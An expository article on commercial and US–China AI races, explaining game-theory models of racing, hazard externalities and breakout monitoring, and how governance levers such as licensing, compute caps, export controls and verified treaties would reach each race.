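# Commercial and interstate AI races, and which governance levers reach each

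## Two races and what a lever must do to reach them

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence before others do, in which each competitor has a reason to go faster than it would alone. The term covers two races. In the commercial race, AI companies compete to build stronger models first, for revenue, investment and market leadership. In the interstate race, governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete to lead in AI for military, economic or political power.

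Writers often treat the two races as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used one definition of "competitive dynamics" for both developers and "state-like actors". Both races carry the danger in that definition, that competitors in a hurry release unsafe systems, but they may need different remedies. One respondent thought there were easy steps the industry could take to slow its own race, such as setting up a jointly owned insurer through which developers would police each other, but was less certain about the situation between countries.

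In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. Critics replied that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Much of the argument since then concerns levers, meaning policy instruments that might change how fast or how safely the racers develop AI.

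### The racers and their prizes

Few companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the most capable level of the day. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index of model capabilities on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Google next. The strongest Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Newer models have appeared since, but much the same companies lead. Meta and Musk's xAI also compete in the United States, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax in China. The Chinese companies compete as hard with one another as with the Americans. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) described a price war in which Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99 per cent and Tencent cut the price of another by nearly 70 per cent.

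The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of China's technology industry have begun building their own models. By November the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, judged that the price war was over and a war over costs was just beginning, with developers using better engineering to reduce what customers spend. American companies face this competition too. According to Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, OpenAI was to cut the price of one model by 80 per cent, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase. So American and Chinese companies are in the same commercial race, which would continue in some form even if their governments had no quarrel.

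Companies race for a commercial prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this race as a contest over arrival dates, in which a developer that reaches the next level sooner is more likely to win the market. The time horizon is short because rivals answer a price cut within weeks and a new model within months, and a company that misses a round may lose customers and investors before the next one.

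Governments compete for larger stakes than companies do, and over a longer period. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes the US–China contest as "first-past-the-post", with global hegemony at stake. He thinks other states are in a different contest, because downloadable models have tended to catch up with the leaders within months, so a country can have good enough AI without building its own. The US and China therefore matter most in the interstate race. Each fears lasting subordination to the other, and a government will run larger risks to avoid that than a company will to avoid a year of poor sales.

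The other great difference is that companies have governments above them, while governments have nothing comparable above them. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, distinguishes a state's direct control through regulation from its indirect influence, through tools such as competition law, over how power spreads among private firms. The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why states arm against each other even when none wants a war. It begins with the absence of any institution that can make and enforce international law. Without one, a policy of restraint that benefits a state if others join in can be disastrous if they do not. The paper adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years.

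In practice the two races are harder to separate. CERRE regards Chinese AI companies as effectively subordinate to state objectives, and finds that US federal policy has moved towards asserting influence over the whole industry in the name of winning the race with China. A government with the authority to slow its companies may therefore have its own reasons to want them to go fast.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes both kinds of competition. According to the report, companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, since a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to a less cautious one. Countries may face the same trade-off between advancing their own AI and slowing it with safety measures, particularly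 if they believe that others are not taking comparable steps. The report uses "may" for both claims and does not estimate how much safety work competition has displaced. It also treats both as market failures, which fits companies better than states because governments usually correct market failures, and states have no government above them.

### Why racers speed up when both would rather slow down

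Suppose two racers must each choose whether to slow down or speed up. The table gives the payoff to one of them; the other's payoffs are the mirror image. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| The racer | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Speeds up | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Speeds up | Speeds up | 2 | 2 |
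| Slows | Speeds up | 1 | 1 |

The first race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival slows, a racer gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by slowing. If the rival speeds up, the racer gets 2 by speeding up and 1 by slowing. Each racer does better by speeding up whatever its rival does, so both speed up and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing. Promises to slow do not help, because each racer would do better by breaking its own. A speed limit that binds every racer equally would help. Jervis observes that when the game is repeated, each player would give up its own freedom to defect if the others lost theirs too.

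The assurance game, which Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, swaps the top two payoffs. A racer that is sure its rival will slow now prefers to slow too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3, but one that expects its rival to speed up still prefers to speed up. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and doubt about the rival is enough to produce the race. People can also overlook the good outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which ranked the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

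Researchers disagree about which game describes the interstate race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, risks war, loss of control and damage to the winner's own political system. They think these dangers are great enough that each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

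Their example shows how much depends on that confidence. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If something lowered the 20 per cent to below 10, the United States would hold back without any change in its values. The choice depends mainly on how a government weighs a shared catastrophe against defeat, which outsiders cannot observe. A measure of security that counts only relative capability assumes that the catastrophe has no weight.

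Companies could be in either game too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing and restraint can both be stable when the risk of disaster is intermediate. In an assurance game, good information and a credible promise may be enough to produce restraint, while in a one-off prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

### Five levers

Competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products. A government can grant companies an antitrust exemption that protects them if they make such an agreement for the sake of safety. The exemption doesn't force them into an agreement, so they still have to want it and keep to it.

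Under national licensing, a developer may not train or release a model without a government's approval. The regulator applies the rule to every developer within its jurisdiction and can refuse approval, delay it or attach conditions. How much licensing slows developers depends on what the regulator requires.

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute one training run may use or one actor may hold. Compute is a physical input, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A legislature can impose a cap on its own companies, or governments can agree on one. Bengio and colleagues point out that rules based on training compute have a weakness, because developers can now also improve results by using more compute when a model is answering.

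A state uses export controls to slow a foreign rival by restricting what suppliers may send abroad, whether chips, chipmaking equipment, software or access to models. The controls do not require the rival's consent, and they do not limit how fast the state's own developers can go.

In a verified treaty, governments accept limits in return for each other's restraint and agree on verification, a way to check that each is keeping its word. They don't need to be friends to do this. Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites Schelling and Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies.

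### The test of reach

Jervis argued that players with no authority above them are more likely to show mutual restraint when restraint becomes more rewarding or less dangerous, when defection becomes less attractive, or when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. For AI, this suggests that a lever reaches a race if it can bind the racers, if others can detect a breach in time, and if it lowers the gain from going faster.

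Whether a lever can bind the racers depends mostly on jurisdiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a sovereign state's borders. A US licence, for instance, can relieve each American developer of the fear that another American developer will go ahead without it, but not of the fear that a Chinese developer will train models in China. Companies may also move to escape a strict rule, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say calls for international coordination. Binding only some of the racers has a limited effect on the others. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace of a common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way.

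Compliance with a binding rule still has to be checked. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for states to cooperate. The same holds for companies, which often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer such capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a shared restraint.

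In a race between states, the worry is a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a decisive lead. The response window is the time the other side has to detect the breakout and act. The necessary length of that window depends on how much harm cheating can do. Jervis argues that a state that can withstand cheating for a while can wait for clear evidence, whereas a vulnerable one will react to the first ambiguous sign. An inspection that takes a year may be adequate for the first state but useless for the second.

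The gain from speed is the easiest part to overlook, because a lever can do real good without changing it. A catastrophe would hurt every developer, but a developer that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving earlier and counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Gan calls the share that falls on others the hazard externality. Better safety work can make a given pace less dangerous without changing this calculation.

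Gan's example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord may lower risk through more safety effort but will not slow the race. This conclusion follows from a model in which every developer freely chooses how much of its compute to use for research. It would not cover an audit that could hold up a release, because the delay would take away some of what the developer gains by being first.

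## Formal models of the race among firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later work on AI races usually starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions hold it back, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster.

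A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − e to each other team, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore how much more a team values its own success than a rival's.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both one half. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero.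 With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if nobody knows any capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes big risks when the runner-up is close. With low enmity and a low µ, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. And if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

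Each team in this model chooses once and can't react to what the others do, so learning about a rival can alarm a team but can't help two teams slow down together.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a choice between speed and safety, but each firm must divide limited resources between the two. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may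 as well race and hope to win. This would also explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since a rule that applied to every firm would relieve the pressure on each to race.

Competition can increase investment in some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary faults, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, where the agency bears the cost. It leaves out catastrophes, which also harm firms that had no part in causing them. Tsoy finds that competing firms that build on someone else's AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit.

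### A race with a clock

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include calendar time, so it cannot show how many months a race saves or the value of those months. Gan's model includes calendar time and covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this period.

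Each developer divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling its compute only doubles its speed, but it also becomes ten times as productive over the period because better models help with it. In the baseline, a developer puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, but progress accelerates so much that the second half of the index takes only about three months.

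At any moment, the hazard of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with the speed of advance, Ḟ. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers at every later level of capability. A year of safety research at the baseline rate multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. The hazard rate λ, summed over the whole period, gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 per cent.

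A developer that goes more slowly reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the danger of that level. At 50 per cent research, an extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, 8.3 per cent allowing for rounding, the value of a month. If safety research produced no knowledge, the value of a month would be negative in this calibration, and even a common rule would not slow any developer.

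### When a developer accepts a month's delay

A developer weighs that value against the gains from speed. Gan assumes the commercial prize is half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

For one of three developers, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 per cent because money now is better than money later, and another 2.5 per cent because the odds of the prize improve. That makes 2.75 per cent. If it delays on its own, it makes only its own third of the industry's hazard safer, so its benefit from the delay is a third of the value of a month. It will therefore accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 per cent. In general, with N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a prize share π and a contest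 sensitivity κ, which measures how strongly the prize rewards a head start, the condition is

value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

If a common rule delays all developers equally, each keeps the same chance of winning the prize, and the delay reduces the whole industry's hazard instead of a third of it. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the safety gained from a month exceeds r, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing developer needs 33 times as much safety from a month's delay before it will accept the delay.

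| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
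| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table would maximise the developers' joint payoff. It ignores everyone else's losses, yet it still nearly stops capability research. Takeoff finishes in 69 months at such a low share only because compute keeps doubling, and by then it is almost 3,000 times its starting level. A rule that slowed research this much might well slow investment in chips too, and Gan lists the fixed growth of compute as one of the model's limits.

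Each developer races harder as more join, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the hazard. The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

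In Gan's model, the prize and the hazard externality each add more risk when the other is present. If speed had no effect on the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If speed still affected the prize but each developer counted the full hazard of its own research, the probability would fall to 33 per cent. The prize therefore explains 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes the prize first, but 39 per cent if Gan removes the externality first.

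### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the sensitivity of the contest so that three racing developers would put exactly 50 per cent of their compute into research. Because none of these inputs is an estimate, the model can't show that developers really race this fast or that the prize drives them. It does show that if they race this fast despite so much danger, impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the required 8.3 per cent, and something else must account for the rest.

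Gan also ran a case in which racing carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, so the gap is 21 percentage points, down from 69. A racing developer requires 6.9 times as much from a month's delay as a common rule requires, down from 33 times. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the prize explains 44 per cent of the gap, down from 65. The direction of the result is the same, but the policy lesson changes because removing the prize does less good when the danger is smaller.

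The calibration fails if the assumed probability of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 per cent, because impatience and the externality alone then push developers past 50 per cent research, even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent for catastrophe. Those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable number should be higher, but a reader who accepts them is near the limit of what the model can fit. The calibration also fails if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. When Gan keeps the original contest sensitivity and shortens takeoff to a year or less, developers race at the 95 per cent limit.

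The model also leaves customer revenue during takeoff out of a developer's payoff, which makes racing look more extreme than it could be. The four developers in the table therefore serve no customers, and put 95 per cent of their compute into research and 5 per cent into safety. Real companies need sales to pay for chips and satisfy investors, which limits how far they can move towards pure research. But that need also adds to the competition over prices and new releases, which the model omits.

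### One developer's restraint, more safety work and open publication

If one of the three developers slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 per cent to 35. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57, a reduction 27 per cent as large as if all three were bound to that pace. A developer that cuts its research share only to 10 per cent does little better, achieving 30 per cent of the reduction that a common rule at that level would. The restrained developer also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize, and would gain by speeding up again.

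If one AI developer slows down, its rivals might not follow. For small changes in pace, Gan shows that rivals also slow when the prize is large relative to what each developer would be worth without it, but speed up when the prize is smaller or there are many developers. Gan's baseline case falls exactly on the boundary between these two responses. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. In both models a commitment can influence rivals, but Gan's gives little reason to expect them to match it.

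More safety work makes developers somewhat safer, but it reduces risk by less than it first appears to because they respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, racing developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4 per cent. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the probability would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged pace, but developers speed up and it falls only to 66. Faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from larger productivity improvements.

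Open publication does much more to slow the race, at least in its ideal form. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and speed would no longer help to win the prize. Each developer's research would also make everyone's models more capable and more dangerous. Each would then face the same trade-off as the whole industry, and they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set, without anyone imposing one.

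Gan gives reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that holds back some research has a private reason to go faster. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's formal model leaves out. Open-weight releases fall even further short, because the developer may release the finished model without the methods that produced it. Gan also treats the danger as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the result does not cover the harm people might do with powerful models that anyone can download.

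### When firms can hold each other back

The developers in Gan's model each choose a fixed research share, so they cannot threaten to speed up if a rival does. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms can avoid all risk by moving along the threshold together.

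The stable outcomes depend on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the gain from racing is so large that neither firm would keep to a shared pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing temporarily even if its rival never slows, so permanent racing is not stable. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The paper works through a case with a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. If the firms start level, its formulas give each firm a payoff of 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing. But against a rival that is certain to race, a leader that slows temporarily gets 1.5 per cent less than if it races too, which is enough to keep both firms racing.

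Better safety research looks more useful in this model than in Gan's. When the threshold advances faster, both cutoffs fall and pacing becomes easier to sustain, because racing adds less to the growth firms could have safely. Firms develop faster, as in Gan's model, but they can do so without leaving the safe path.

A firm can use hidden capabilities to build a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed and L is the lag in months before its rival sees a new model. If safety advances at half of top speed, a six-month lag allows a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At low hazard, pacing fails however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In the middle range, it can survive only up to some maximum lag, provided the hazard never rises past the upper cutoff. Racing remains a possible outcome at every lag, so faster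 disclosure can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at or before the level of capability at which a firm would want to stop even if it believed that its rival would advance no further. The argument works backwards from that level, where a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and endless racing can become stable.

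Trust also matters, because two firms that are both willing to stop will still race until disaster strikes if each suspects strongly enough that the other never will. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make this worse. Where trust is moderate, two firms may be willing to stop at the same moment, but if each can quickly confirm whether the other has stopped, each prefers to wait and see. In the paper's example, with about an 8 per cent chance that a rival is willing to stop, joint stopping is possible only when news takes longer than 2.3 units of time on average. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when the delay drops below about 0.6 units.

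These results and those of Armstrong and colleagues have opposite implications for transparency, mainly because they concern different information. A firm that knows how capable a rival is can judge how hard it must race, and if it learns promptly that the rival has slowed down, it can slow down in return. Monitoring a lab will often reveal both kinds of information, and no model here includes both effects.

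The models also differ on whether greater danger encourages restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard favours pacing. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms in a crowded market keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. *Racing to Ruin* identifies another exception, which arises when models already in use would remain dangerous even if firms stopped racing. A higher background risk then prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

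### Limits on speed and audits of safety

In Gan's model, a common rule on research lowers the hurdle from 8.3 per cent to 0.25, but a safety audit leaves it unchanged. Gan therefore thinks the White House accord will not slow the race. But the rule has to last to reduce risk much more than an audit does. If it may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent, compared with 54 per cent when developers race with a quarter of their compute on safety. Reducing the probability to 6 per cent requires more than four years of delay. A short pause and a demanding safety standard are therefore closer in effect than the headline figures suggest.

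The effect of a limit also depends on what it applies to. Gan's rule fixes the share of compute that goes to research, so compute that leaves research can go to customers. For total resources, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more always brings AGI closer, but that the effect on the risk of disaster changes sign at the critical market size. UChicago Harris adds that with few competitors, extra resources may improve safety, because firms then have room to spend on safety too. A compute cap on a handful of developers could therefore delay AGI but make its arrival more dangerous, unless the cap came with a minimum level of safety work.

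Audits could also reveal a firm's progress to its rivals, an effect that Gan's model does not include. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a developer could report its progress before it releases a model, which would shorten the time a firm can break a shared pace unseen. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. Even if rivals did learn the findings, the reports would support restraint only where firms already have reason to prefer it. Below the lower cutoff, each firm would rather race even when it can see its rival's progress, and only a rule that binds both firms would slow them down.

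## Formal models of the race among states

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country to the takeoff model Gan uses for the commercial race. Under the common rule in the commercial version, developers would put only 0.06 per cent of their compute into capability research. A government could impose that rule at home, but Gan calculates that a foreign rival that kept racing would overtake the domestic developers after about 13.6 months.

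No authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China, so an agreement between them will last only if each prefers keeping it to breaking it. One country leads, while the other has less compute but can copy some of what the leader does. Fudenberg and Koh think their results for two firms might also apply to the two countries. But a firm in their model loses only profit when its rival gets ahead, while a government may fear for its security.

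### How a follower catches up

Gan starts the follower six months behind the leader. Its speed is

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results through publication, copying, staff moves or theft. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and Gan sets δ at 10.6 per cent.

Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, so a follower that kept pace with a moving leader slows down once the leader halts. The arithmetic is simplest if the follower's own research has a constant speed, a. Let G be the gap when the leader halts, and let u = δG/a be the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. The follower then catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months. At its old speed it would have covered the same gap in G/(a + δG) months, which is the leader's raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time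 by the raw lead gives

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion this ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, the ratio is 2, and the lead lasts 12 months. In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, the corresponding share is 81 per cent.

Gan chose the amount of diffusion to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower would be four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. Nobody has measured the 81 per cent. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

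A leader that slows down stays ahead if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Gan puts that speed at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Since speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader can match it by using about 0.86 per cent of its compute for research. But its lead would eventually be too small to give it time to react to anything the follower did.

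### When slower development at home raises global risk

Gan tests several domestic rules while the follower keeps racing. One rule, a monthly risk ceiling, slows the leader's developers just enough to hold the hazard at a fixed level and moves the freed compute into safety research. Another makes developers wait before they use a new model for AI research. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65, and the delay would lower it to 68, but with a follower racing, both rules make the world less safe.

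| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global probability of catastrophe if all danger ends when one country finishes takeoff | The same if each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Delay before new models do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
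| 0.85% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

The ceiling and the delay slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up with equally capable models but less safety knowledge, which it accumulates at half the leader's rate. The follower's contribution to the global probability rises from 13 percentage points in a full-speed race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the delay. A leader that keeps to 5 per cent research and 25 per cent safety spreads its slowdown over the whole takeoff. The follower still contributes 31 points, but the leader's contribution falls from 67 points to 11. At 0.85 per cent research, the leader takes so long that the follower contributes 64 points.

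The middle column depends on the large assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to intervene against the other's. A slow leader then delays the end of that danger. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, neither rule raises global risk, though neither helps much, because a full-speed race already carries a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe. In that case the slowest policy in the table does best, since the follower has less to copy and more time to build safety knowledge. Gan's warning about domestic rules therefore applies if an early finish by the leader would protect everyone. The warning also assumes that the follower keeps to its planned programme whatever the leader does.

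The leader can gain time by slowing the follower. Better security at the leader's laboratories might halve diffusion, which would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Hardware restrictions might halve the growth of the follower's research capacity, which would lengthen it from 12 months to 13.3. Gan does not include the cost of either measure or ask whether a government could achieve these reductions.

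### An agreement that each side would keep

If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the global probability of catastrophe falls to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months. If both pause for 24 months, the probability falls to 7 per cent, and if both pause for 36 months, it falls to 2.3 per cent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. Otherwise, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

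Each country would still gain from a successful breakout. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both wait and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out while the other waits, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, with control shared equally unless one country breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both wait, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and waiting subtracts 0.2. The payoff when both wait is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

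The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses it, both race. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose whether to pause or advance in secret. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. If they discover it within the response window, w, the other country restarts its programme and both get the payoff from racing. The threat to restart is credible because the payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

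Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter a breakout. With a discovery rate of m per month and a response window of w months, the probability of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A successful breakout adds 2.2 to the racing payoff and mutual restraint adds 1.5, so a breakout is no better than restraint on average if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. Both countries also have to accept the monitoring, which lowers each one's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

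At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, 0.0319 discoveries a month are enough to leave a cheater worse off on average. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, and 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed. A government that judges a treaty by the worst case would hardly find this reassuring. To keep the success rate to 10 per cent, it would need 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

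### The shrinking response window

Compute keeps growing during the pause, although neither country's capability changes. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and covers the same gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
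| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. An inspection standard can become too slow before then. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breakout are fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

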